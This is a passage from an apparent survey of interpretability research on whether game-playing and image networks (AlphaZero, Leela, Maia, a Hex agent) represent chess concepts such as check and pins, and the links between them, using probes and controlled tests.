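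When a language model gets two concepts wrong together, that might not show a link between them. A model that has lost track of a rook will misjudge both the check and the pin that depend on it, even if it handles the two concepts separately. Asking the model where the pieces are would help to distinguish mistakes about the position from mistakes about the concepts.

Counting contradictions is a more direct method. For example, four yes-or-no questions about a chess position are whether White is in check, whether a pawn is giving check, whether it is a double check, and whether White has a legal block. They have 16 possible sets of answers, but only six are consistent with the definitions. If White is not in check, the other three answers must be no. If White is in check and has a block, the check is neither double nor from a pawn. If White is in check and has no block, the two remaining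 answers can be anything, which gives four more sets.

A system that answered by tossing a fair coin would be consistent in 6/16 of positions, or 37.5%, whereas one that always answered no would be consistent in all of them. Consistency across all positions can also mislead when a concept is rare. If pawns gave check in one position in 200, a system that labelled every pawn check as a pawn check but not as a check would contradict itself in only 0.5% of positions. It is more useful to measure the rate of contradiction in positions where the tie applies, which for this system is 100%.

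### Four tests based on Fodor's theory

Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on Fodor's theory and used pictures rather than games. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy), so there were eight simple concepts in all. A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

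The study tested five image networks. Two came from CLIP, a system trained on images and their captions, and one had been trained to classify photographs. The other two started from random parameters and were trained only on the new images. Linear classifiers predicted the simple concepts and the class names from each network's activations.

The first test was for grounding, meaning that the right visible properties determine the name. The networks chose the right class about 98% of the time on minimal pairs that differed in one simple concept. The researchers then made the test harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training images. The pretrained networks still reached 75% accuracy on images where colour no longer indicated the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so they relied only partly on colour.

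The researchers next tested reuse. They trained a probe for layout on classes that shared one shape and outline, then tested it on classes with other shapes and outlines. Accuracy was around 75%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, and higher when the probe had seen more combinations. This suggests that the networks represented "vertical" in much the same way whatever was arranged vertically. This experiment is the probe version of the test described above for a bishop pinning a knight.

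To test for modularity, Lovering and Pavlick removed a concept from the activations. They found the directions that best separated the three layouts and erased the differences along them. Probes could no longer reliably identify the layout, but they could usually still identify the shape and outline. When they had fitted their tools on only a few classes, removing one concept sometimes damaged the others.

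All five networks failed the last test, which was for causation. If a network recognises a dax by its layout, shape and outline, removing the layout should leave it unable to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout. The classifier that named the classes still told them apart far better than chance. When the researchers removed more directions, performance got worse on all the concepts, including the ones they had meant to preserve.

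One possible reason is that the networks represented each class as a unit as well as its parts, and the names depended only on the unit. Another is that the method of removal erased only information that a linear classifier could use. Lovering and Pavlick accept that better tools might give a different result, so the failure doesn't prove that the parts played no causal role.

A follow-up used a form of joint scoring. If a network recognises a class through its parts, its errors about the class should follow from its errors about the parts. Overall accuracy on classes was close to what combining the probes for the parts would give, but on individual images the mistakes mostly differed until the final layer. When the probe indicated that the network had mistaken an oval for a rectangle, the network did not reliably output the matching rectangle class. Similar overall accuracy therefore establishes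 little about whether the errors are related. Lovering and Pavlick call the mismatch in errors inconclusive too, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

The tests have a more basic limit as a model for chess, because their classes are plain conjunctions. A dax, for example, is horizontal, oval and clean. Check by a pawn requires more than the presence of a check and a pawn, since the same $x$ in the formula must be both the pawn and the attacker. If a rook gives check while a black pawn stands idle on a7, that condition is not met. Pins require still more, because "the rook pins the bishop" and "the bishop pins the rook" have the same parts in different roles. A network could pass all four tests and be unable to tell these cases apart.

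### How a network could record who attacks whom

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could represent roles. It starts from the common hypothesis that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of features, each of which is a direction. A sum works well for an unordered set. But if $x$ is the direction for "rook" and $y$ the direction for "bishop", then $x+y = y+x$, so the sum is the same whichever piece pins the other.

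One solution is to transform each direction according to its role before adding. With two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, the network could compute

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $x$ is the pinning piece and $y$ the pinned one. Swapping the pieces now gives a different result. To find out whether the pinning piece is a rook, a later layer can measure how far $r$ points in the direction $Ax$. This works approximately if the transformed directions are nearly at right angles to one another, though fitting twice as many directions into the same space makes the reading less accurate.

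Transformers could also represent a pin with a pointer or with matching labels. Leela's transformer has separate activations for each square, so those for e3 could include a pointer to the pinning rook's square, in effect the address e8. Alternatively, the activations for the two squares could include matching labels. Wattenberg and Viégas cite studies that found signs of both mechanisms in language models. A probe that looks for one fixed direction could miss the labels, because their values may be arbitrary and only the match between them carries information.

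An older idea is to multiply every number in $x$ by every number in $y$, giving the table $xy^{\top}$. This preserves the roles, but AlphaZero has 256 activations for each square, so the table would have 65,536 entries and a network would need to compress it. The evidence that trained networks do anything like this is mixed.

These possibilities affect how one should interpret a probe's results. Under the formula $Ax+By$, "bishop" has one direction as the pinning piece and another as the pinned piece. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A probe trained only on pinned bishops could fail on pinning bishops, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network had two unrelated concepts. The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for changing the network's behaviour, which may be another reason Lovering and Pavlick's causal test failed.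 With the multiplied version, each combination can have its own direction, and the directions for rare combinations may be nearly impossible to find without vast amounts of data. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture about idealised networks and call for experiments.

### A chess test of whole and parts

The published experiment closest to a test of the check cluster concerns a different combination, the knight fork, in which one knight attacks the king and queen at once. *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the smallest version of Maia 3, a transformer that predicts the moves people play. The post investigates whether the network treats a fork as a check plus an attack on the queen or as a separate concept.

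The design compares four versions of a position with the same knight move. In one it forks the king and queen. Deleting the queen leaves only the check, moving the king elsewhere leaves only the attack on the queen, and the fourth version has neither. The author read off the network's score for the move at each depth, by treating the unfinished calculation as if it were the final one, and combined the four scores:

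$$I = \text{fork} - \text{check only} - \text{queen only} + \text{neither}.$$

The last term adds back the move's basic score, which is subtracted twice because the other two versions each include it. If the fork adds nothing beyond its parts, $I$ is zero. $I$ stayed near zero for most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end, and the author takes this as evidence that the network mostly adds up the parts.

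The point at which the score jumped followed a similar pattern. The jump came at the attention step of the sixth of eight blocks in 92% of the forks, about 70% of the positions with only a check, 32% of those with only an attack on the queen and 6% of those with neither. Removing the output of one component of that step, called an attention head, stopped the fork from being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head did so in at most 11.

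But that head seems to respond to the shape of a knight's move. In early results, the network also used it for strong knight moves that were not forks, but not for pawn forks. The head may help the network select knight moves in general, in which case its importance for forks is weak evidence about how the network represents forks.

The sums also measure only how much the network favours a move. A check and a threat to the queen could each increase that preference even if the network doesn't represent forks. Deleting the queen also changes the material on the board, which affects how much the network favours every other move. Since one knight makes all the threats, the design can't show whether the network represents that the same piece attacks both targets. A fifth version, with the knight attacking the king and another piece attacking the queen, would test that.

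### Searching for concepts by their relations

To train a probe, an experimenter normally labels positions, for example by marking which ones are checks, and looks for a matching pattern in the activations. Kaarel Hänni and five colleagues proposed starting from the relations between concepts instead. The experimenter lists several concepts and how they are related, then searches the network for a set of features that satisfy those relations. If the search succeeds, the network has that structure, and nobody had to label the positions to find it.

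The proposal resembles a method in philosophy called Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey. A theory often introduces several new terms together and explains each through the others, as in "electrons have charge" and "electrons cause lightning". Ramsification treats the terms as blanks and gives them whatever meanings make the theory as true as possible. This fits the view that concepts get their content from their place in a structure, and it can handle the slight circularity of defining check and king through each other.

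Hänni based this on an earlier method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, for finding what a language model treats as true. The method looks for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation and never falls midway between true and false. The feature it found matched the truth of the statements fairly well, although the method used no labels.

For chess, let $c(s)$ and $p(s)$ be candidate features for check and pawn check, with values between 0 and 1. One could turn the tie between them into a penalty,

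$$p(s)\,\bigl(1-c(s)\bigr),$$

which is large only if $p$ is close to 1 and $c$ close to 0. Adding similar penalties for the other ties and averaging over many positions gives a quantity for the search to minimise.

Hänni expected that unintended features would often satisfy the relations. In the simplest case, a $p$ that is always 0 reduces this penalty to zero, so the search must also require features that vary. In a subtler case, Burns and colleagues used paired statements that ended in "Yes" and "No". A feature that encoded only the last word met both conditions, so they had to adjust the activations to remove it.

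Attacks on the queen are an especially difficult case in chess because they have the same geometrical relations as attacks on the king. For either piece, a pawn's attack is one kind of attack, and no piece can block it. A piece that blocks a rook's attack on either one is then the only piece between the two. The king differs because a player may not leave it under attack. To settle which piece the features concern, the search would therefore need to relate them to legal moves or use a few labelled positions.

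If such a search found features for check and related concepts, and those features also affected the network's moves, that would be strong evidence of relational grasp. Features that only fit the relations would be weaker evidence, because the network might compute each one separately, without using one to compute another. Hänni raises a similar doubt about identifying a concept with the inputs that activate it, since the concept of a planet should also be related to the concepts of a star and gravity. When the proposal appeared, the team had not yet run the new experiments it described.

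### Three levels of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers a way to grade what such experiments might find. Like Hiebert and Carpenter, Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, but they distinguish three levels of it by what the network does internally. Their board-game example is Othello, but the concept of check in chess shows both the appeal of the scheme and where it needs care.

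The lowest level is conceptual understanding. A network reaches it when one feature responds to the different appearances of the same thing and to little else, and affects the output. For check, the feature would have to respond to a pawn on f2 attacking a king on e1 and to a bishop attacking a king from across the board, but not to attacks on the queen. Beckmann and Queloz also include definitional connections at this level, such as the one between "cat" and "mammal", so a link from check to attack would belong here.

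In the next kind, called state-of-the-world understanding, the network connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise, such as the fact that a pawn is giving check in this position. The network has to revise these representations as the pieces move. It could be good at this by tracking checks and pins accurately but separately, without having anything that explains why a blocking piece becomes pinned.

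Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that produces many facts from one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small transformer trained to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. It first memorised its training sums and did badly on new ones. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle, and they confirmed this by switching off that mechanism in one test and everything else in another.

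The equivalent in chess would be a single calculation of whether a move leaves the player's own king under attack. It would explain why the bishop can't capture on f2, why a block works, why a double check forces the king to move and why the en passant capture above is illegal. Most of the deductive links from the last section belong at this level. They follow from the rules, but a network could still memorise them one by one.

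A network may be at different levels for different parts of chess. Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models run a "motley mix" of mechanisms side by side, from memorised examples to general rules. In one case they cite, a model had a mechanism that followed the logic of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises were implausible. A chess network might likewise calculate that Bxf2 exposes the king but also have a strong tendency to capture checking pawns. If that tendency overrode the calculation, the illegal move would show that the network had failed to apply the rule, but not that it lacked the rule.

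## Reading concepts from a network's activations

A network can represent a rule and still choose a move that breaks it, so researchers look for concepts in its activations as well as its moves, usually with a probe. A probe for check uses the activations of one layer to predict whether the side to move is in check. Training an accurate probe is fairly easy. It is much harder to tell whether the network has the concept of check or only something that tends to accompany it, and harder still to tell whether its concept of check is connected to its concepts of pins and blocks.

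### Training a probe

To build a probe for check, a researcher collects positions and has a chess program label each one 1 if the side to move is in check and 0 if not. The researcher runs every position through the game network, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

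$$\hat{c} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A large positive sum gives a probability near 1, and a large negative sum gives one near 0. In the version that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, training chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat{c}_n - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|,$$

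where $c_n$ is the label of the $n$th position. The first term measures the probe's errors. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, and tends to push most of them to zero. The result is a sparse linear probe, which uses only a few of the activations. The researcher then measures its accuracy on positions that played no part in training it.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could itself learn to work out attacks from any record of where the pieces stand. Its success would then be little evidence of what the network computes. A sparse linear probe can only add up numbers that the network has already computed. Sparsity also makes the probe less likely to memorise its training positions, which is a real danger because each layer of AlphaZero has so many activations.

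For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They rescaled accuracy $a$ to a score $s = 2a - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

### What to compare a probe with

The pieces on the board already determine whether White is in check, so no layer can contain more information about check than the input does. But a layer can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. To measure how much the layers do this, McGrath and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the network's input.

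A linear probe can't fully read check from the squares the pieces stand on. Suppose the white king is on a1 or e1 and a black rook is on a8 or e8, with nothing between them and the other pieces unchanged. White is in check when both pieces are on the same file. A linear probe adds one number for the king's square, $k_a$ or $k_e$, to another for the rook's, $r_a$ or $r_e$, and answers "check" if the total exceeds some threshold $t$. To be right about all four positions it would need

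$$k_a + r_a > t,\quad k_e + r_e > t,\quad k_a + r_e < t,\quad k_e + r_a < t.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $k_a+k_e+r_a+r_e > 2t$, and adding the last two gives the opposite, so no such probe exists. If a linear probe does much better on a layer's activations than on the input, the layers in between must have combined the positions of the pieces in a useful way.

A network's activations might help a probe by accident. Even a network with random parameters combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and some of those combinations will be useful to the probe. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one therefore matters as much as comparing it with the input. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero from the start of its training to the end, which allows both comparisons. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. If those probes had succeeded,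 a probe's success at detecting check would have shown only that the activations made any labels for the positions easy to learn.

### Check, threats and material in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive and removed the duplicates. Using human games kept the test positions the same throughout training, whereas AlphaZero's own games changed as it learned. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including pins and forks. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at every layer and at many points in a million-step training run, which shows when and at what depth the concept became readable.

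Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. In the trained network, probes for check, captures of the queen and threats in general grew more accurate over the early layers. Probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move kept growing more accurate through the whole network. A second training run gave similar results.

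The results for material were different. The number of pieces each player has could be read from every layer and from the input. The difference in material between the players became readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers. Stockfish's broader measure of threats was easiest to read in an early layer of the trained network and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A network may therefore have computed a concept in an earlier layer even if a probe can't read it from the last one.

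The structure of AlphaZero's network partly explains the gradual rise for check. Its basic operation, a convolution, combines the numbers for a square with those for the eight squares around it. When a pawn on f2 gives check to a king on e1, a single convolution can combine information about both pieces. When a rook on e8 gives check to the same king, no activation can depend on both pieces until at least the fourth convolution. McGrath and colleagues describe the same delay for long-distance captures of the queen. The probe's accuracy on check may therefore rise because different kinds of check become readable one after another, even if the network has no single representation that covers them all.

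Sparse probes can also miss information that a network represents separately for each square. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations, one for each square, that indicate when a queen on that square can be captured. A sparse probe might use only the activations for the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest. Probes for check could have the same problem, since most kings spend much of the game on a few squares. Concepts involving pawns had a disproportionate share of the low scores, perhaps because there are more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can't cover them all. A probe might therefore score poorly on check by a pawn even if the network represents it.

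A probe can partly measure something other than the concept it is labelled with. One probe, for example, predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position from AlphaZero's tenth layer. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account. A probe labelled "check" could likewise respond to danger around the king or to a shortage of legal moves.

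### Check on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the same method to two agents they had trained by self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. For each of four concepts, they collected 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it from games between different versions of the agents. As expected, probes trained on random labels scored about zero.

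The 4 × 5 agent soon developed a readable representation of which side was ahead in material. Threats to the opponent's queen became readable about 30 rounds of training later, and threats of checkmate after about 50 rounds. Check remained only weakly readable throughout, which surprised the researchers because check severely limits the available moves. In the 6 × 6 agent, check was also weakly readable at first, but its representation kept developing throughout training.

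Hammersborg and Strümke describe the 4 × 5 agent as playing optimally. They had worked out the full tree of possible games, in which best play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all of its games. This is good evidence that the agent plays competently, but it doesn't prove that it plays optimally, since two players who overlook the same moves can also draw with each other. Comparing the agent's moves with the full tree would have settled the question.

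*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) later probed a full-size Leela network with almost the same design as AlphaZero's. It tested 12 versions of the network, saved during training, for eight concepts and a set of random labels. Check was the first concept to become strongly readable, followed by threats to either queen.

| Network | Board | Design | How readable check was |
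|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller agent | 4 × 5 | 32 filters per layer, no skip connections | weakly, throughout training |
| Larger agent | 6 × 6 | 64 filters per layer, skip connections | increasingly, mostly near the output |
| Leela | 8 × 8 | 20 blocks, skip connections | strongly, before the other concepts |
| AlphaZero | 8 × 8 | 20 blocks, skip connections | increasingly over the early layers |

A filter computes one number for each square, and a skip connection carries a layer's numbers forward unchanged so that later layers can still use them.

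Masking, which restricts an agent to legal moves, can't explain why the 4 × 5 agent's result was weaker than the others, because AlphaZero and Leela also play with a mask and check became readable in both. Masking could explain how the 4 × 5 agent managed without a strong representation of check.

Another explanation, from Hammersborg and Strümke, is that legal moves make up a smaller share of all moves on the 4 × 5 board. They don't explain why that would make check less important to the network. The 4 × 5 agent also had half as many filters as the 6 × 6 agent, no skip connections and an eighth as many training games, so its probes had fewer activations to work with and its network had less opportunity to develop the concept. Even before training, material advantage and threats of checkmate were readable in the 6 × 6 agent, which the researchers attribute to its size and skip connections.

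A controlled comparison would train two copies of one network on the same board. The program would mask illegal moves before calculating the training error for the first copy, and only afterwards for the second. The first copy would therefore never receive an error for illegal moves. If check were harder to read from that copy's activations, the fact that the program rules out illegal moves for the network would be at least part of the explanation.

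The layers where check can be detected also vary between networks. In the 6 × 6 agent, it was mostly detectable near the output, which Hammersborg and Strümke think makes sense for a concept that directly affects which moves are available. In AlphaZero, it was already becoming detectable over the early layers. Even with the same label, a probe near the output might be detecting a consequence of check, such as the small number of good moves, while one in an early layer might be detecting the attack on the king.

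### Links between AlphaZero's concepts

Scoring concepts separately doesn't show how they are related. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) drew graphs of the links between concepts in AlphaZero. They were looking for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior ones, and looked for a sparse direction in the activations along which the preferred positions scored higher. They kept the directions that helped to train a weaker version of the network and were better explained by AlphaZero's games than by human games.

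The graphs connect these new concepts with familiar ones. One new concept, which involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, had strong positive links to both White's space (the area of the board White controls) and recapturing a piece. A second concept, giving up material for space, had a negative link to king safety. Schut and colleagues checked these links against example positions and found that they made sense. In one example, White advances the pawns in front of their own king.

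According to Schut and colleagues, the weight of a link depends both on how strongly two concepts are related and on how often they occur together. The graphs therefore at least partly reflect correlations across positions. A graph of check and pins, for example, might link them simply because both are common when a king is exposed. To show that the connection lies inside the network, a researcher would have to change the activations for one concept and see whether the other changed as expected.

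The study provides some evidence that its directions matter for play, though this evidence doesn't concern the links in the graphs. Strengthening the direction for a known strategic theme helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was larger for directions that had scored better on unseen positions. After four grandmasters studied examples of the new concepts, their combined results rose from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52 on fresh puzzles. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from practice.

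### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

A probe may also do well because its test positions look like its training positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this similarity by using Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The rules for attacks and checks are the same, but memorised openings are of little use. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

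Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary positions labelled with six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares for a knight). Strong players then picked out 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The researchers report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20% on these positions, and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns.

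Their own table shows smaller falls. Across the six themes and three types of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and by 7.6 on average. These falls are about 2% to 15% of the original accuracy. Accuracy fell most for knight outposts and pawn play in the centre, and least for control of the centre.

Some fall in accuracy was likely regardless of what the network had learned. The two sets of positions came from different sources and were labelled by different experts, so "control of the centre" may not mean quite the same thing in both. A probe can also learn a pattern found only in ordinary chess, even if the network represents the theme more generally. When the researchers trained probes on Chess960 alone, accuracy was often even lower, but 240 positions are very few for training a probe on 1,024 activations. The results show that these probes don't transfer perfectly,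 but they don't establish that the network lacks the concepts.

Strategic themes are also a poor substitute for check, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a position is an example of good central play, whereas the rules determine whether the king is in check. Repeating the experiment with check and pins would remove this uncertainty about labels, and a program could generate as many Chess960 examples as the probes needed.

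### Accurate probes and weak moves

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study, and pins are among the concepts it covers. It examines Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. With the same parameters, Maia-2 imitates a beginner or a strong player depending on the rating it receives. The researchers investigated whether it represents fewer chess concepts when it imitates a beginner.

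The researchers trained probes for 172 concepts. Most concern whether a particular square holds a piece with more attackers than defenders. Ten concern absolute pins, one for each kind of pinned piece on each side, and seven concern forks. None of the 172 is the concept of being in check. Each probe used up to 10,000 positions, half with the concept and half without. There was a separate set of probes for each of 11 rating levels.

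The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at one level also worked at the others with little loss of accuracy. In the test positions, however, Maia-2's share of best moves rose from 14% at ratings below 1200 to 89% at ratings between 1800 and 1999. Part of that rise is due to how the researchers selected the positions, since they chose ones in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. The result still shows that probe accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well a network acts on a concept.

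Maia-2's design makes the stability of the probes less surprising. Convolutional layers process the board before the rating has any influence. The rating then affects how two transformer blocks combine the results, but skip connections carry the original board features past those blocks. If the early layers already encode which pieces are pinned, a probe is likely to find that information at every rating. Jiao and colleagues do not describe a comparison with an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much of the 96% depends on training.

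To test whether the weaker settings could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. Strengthening features associated with a concept, without retraining, raised it to 43%. The information needed for good moves was therefore present at low ratings, but the original final layer made little use of it.

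A final layer trained on positions for one concept did not generally help with the others, and beyond the lowest ratings it did worse on them than the original layer. Maia-2 could store its concepts separately, or the narrow training could have damaged the final layer's ability to handle other positions. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

This study counts a knight fork only if the knight is not pinned, so its definitions would suit a test of whether the network has learned how forks and pins are related. One could take a position with a fork, move an enemy rook so that it pins the knight, and check whether the fork probe's output changes. A probe that ignored pins completely could still have almost the same ordinary accuracy, because few of the test positions are likely to contain a pinned knight that would otherwise be giving a fork.

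The pin labels would also allow a simple test of whether the network represents pins compositionally, in which a probe trained only on pinned knights has to recognise pinned bishops. Without such a test, we can't rule out that ten accurate probes, each trained separately, are reading ten unrelated representations.

### What accurate probes leave open

Agreement between two probes is weak evidence of a connection for the same reason. Suppose one probe detects check, another detects check by a pawn, and each is right in 96% of positions. They contradict each other when the second outputs yes and the first outputs no, which requires at least one of them to be wrong. This can happen in at most 8% of positions, however the network computes the two concepts. Any two accurate probes will be consistent in most positions because they match labels that follow the rules of chess.

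A high score for check can also hide a complete failure on a rare kind of check. Let $q$ be the share of checks that come only from a pawn. If half the test positions are checks, and a probe is right about everything except these pawn checks, its accuracy is $1 - q/2$ and its score is

$$s = 2\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right)-1 = 1-q.$$

If pawns gave a hypothetical 3% of checks, the probe would score 0.97 while missing every pawn check. Reporting the score separately for each kind of checking piece would reveal this, and would only require sorting the existing test positions.

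McGrath and colleagues point out another difficulty in separating a concept from whatever accompanies it. If a queen is in an absolute pin, an experimenter who moves her off the line to prevent her capture puts the king in check. Moving the attacking piece away instead avoids the check but also removes the pin. Because the rules link these concepts, some of the minimal pairs an experimenter would want don't exist, and the real positions used to train a probe always contain the concepts in their usual combinations.

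Finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested this separately in Hex, and other researchers have changed the activations directly to see whether the network's moves change.

### Training on rooks and testing on pawns

For most of the chess probes above, the training and test positions contained the same mixture of cases. A more demanding control would be to train a probe for check using only checks by rooks and queens, and test it on checks by pawns. The probe should still work if the network has one representation of check that covers every attacker, and should fail if the network has a separate detector for each kind of attack.

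A queen on f2 attacks a king on e1 along the same diagonal as a pawn would, so a probe trained on close-range queen checks might recognise the shape of the attack. Training on rook checks alone would make the test stricter. The test should include positions where a pawn stands next to the king without giving check, such as a black pawn on e2 with the king on e1. The king should also stand on similar squares in the training and test sets, so that a sparse probe doesn't fail just because it has no weights on the right squares. In a convolutional network, averaging each filter's output over the whole board before training the probe would reduce that problem further.

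Two more probes would help interpret the result. A probe trained on checks by all pieces would show how well a linear probe can possibly detect pawn checks in that layer. A probe trained on rook checks in an untrained network would show how much transfer comes from the architecture alone.

Even if a probe trained on rook checks also detected pawn checks, it might have learned to detect only the sharp drop in legal moves that every check causes. Testing it on positions with few legal moves but no check, such as a king hemmed in by its own pieces, would help to rule this out. If the probe missed pawn checks, the network might still connect the two kinds of check elsewhere. As Wattenberg and Viégas suggest, a network could use different directions for the same concept in different roles and still bring them together in a later layer. Running the test at every layer would show whether separate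 signals for rook and pawn checks eventually merge into one, as they would have to for the network to apply the same rule to both.

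## Testing whether a network can use a concept in play

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by setting up positions that a player can win only by using it. Lovering and colleagues did this for patterns in Hex. They also trained probes to detect the same patterns, so they could compare when the agent began to use a concept with when a probe could detect it.

### Nine patterns in Hex

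The main agent, which Andy Jones had trained on a 9 × 9 board, combines an eight-layer network with a search of 64 simulations per move. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of this size. The first player in Hex can always win with perfect play, so the agent must have made a losing mistake in each of the other 8%.

The bridge is the simplest of the nine patterns. In this diagram, B marks a black piece, and each cell touches the two beside it, two in the row above and two in the row below.

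```
. . B . .
 . x y . .
  . B . . .
```

The empty cells x and y each touch both black pieces. If White plays one of these cells, Black can join the pieces by playing the other, so White can't separate them, even by moving first.

The crescent, the trapezoid and the span are larger patterns that offer several ways to join pieces. An edge pattern guarantees that a single piece can reach the edge of the board. Two more patterns concern ladders, in which one player keeps pushing towards an edge and the other must block each time. At a bottleneck, the defender wins because the blocks form a chain across the board. With a ladder escape, the attacker breaks through using a piece already placed further along.

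A player can use the last two patterns to rule out moves. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. Captured cells are empty cells that one player effectively owns. If the opponent plays in one of them, the owner can reply in another and make the opponent's move worthless.

Some of these concepts depend on others, much as pins depend on attacks. The definition of a captured cell refers to dead cells, and the larger connecting patterns contain bridges. All nine concepts depend on which cells touch.

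### Probes and forced positions

Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards per concept, using about 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and trained probes on the network's activations for those boards too. A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well on the real and rearranged boards, because the rearrangement only relabels the cells. If the probes on the activations do better for the real boards, the network must be processing them in a way that depends on the actual layout of Hex.

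The tests of play used 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, the researchers placed the pattern on the board, connected it to Black's two edges and extended White's chains up to it. They then added a few pieces to make the position valid. White played x or y, and Black had to play the other cell or lose.

The positions had to be this critical because the agent has no incentive to win quickly. Its training rewards a win equally however many moves it takes. On one board where Black could win immediately, the search usually chose a move that formed a bridge and won a turn later. On another, Black had three bridges that guaranteed victory, but in 49 of 100 continuations the agent took more moves than it needed. When Lovering and colleagues removed the threat of immediate defeat from their tests, the agent passed them less often, though it may have learned the patterns just as well.

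By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting and ladder concepts to win. However, the tests all involve stopping an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain, so this is weaker evidence for seven separate concepts than it seems. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that pass rates varied slightly between concepts and that the agent still had to find the right move for each pattern.

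Search also makes some of the tests easier, because White can win on the turn after a wrong reply inside the bridge. The policy's choices without search are more informative about the network. They improved too, but later than the agent's choices with search.

The probes worked best in the final layers when a pattern already connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it stood alone. The researchers suggest that the connected patterns require information from more of the board, or that the network represents them close to its output because they directly determine the next move. The network may also represent connected and isolated bridges separately. Training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other, at each layer, would help to settle this.

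### Moves that change nothing

The agent did worse with dead and captured cells. In these tests, it played against itself from the given position and failed if it ever filled one of the useless cells. At the end of training, it still failed about 25% of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for these two concepts.

A player who understands dead cells might still fill one if she is so far ahead or behind that the wasted move wouldn't change the result. The lower probe accuracy suggests that the network represents these concepts less well, but the 25% figure alone can't show whether the network fails to recognize dead cells or fills them because the result would be the same anyway. A better test would use pairs of positions that differ only in the placement of one piece, with a cell dead in one position and live in the other, and check whether the policy gives the cell more probability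 when it is live.

Captured cells are defined in terms of dead cells, so this pair could also test whether a network understands how the two concepts are related. An agent that fills captured cells because it fails to see that the opponent's reply would make the move dead should also misjudge the resulting dead cell. Lovering and colleagues scored the two concepts separately, so their results don't show whether the two errors occur together.

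### Using a bridge before learning which cells touch

The researchers tested 21 versions of the agent saved during training. The agent's use of the concepts in play began to improve before the accuracy of the probes did, though both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first, and that the network learns them as it is trained to predict the search's choices. The exception was the ladder patterns, which probes could detect easily from early on, perhaps because they occur only along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

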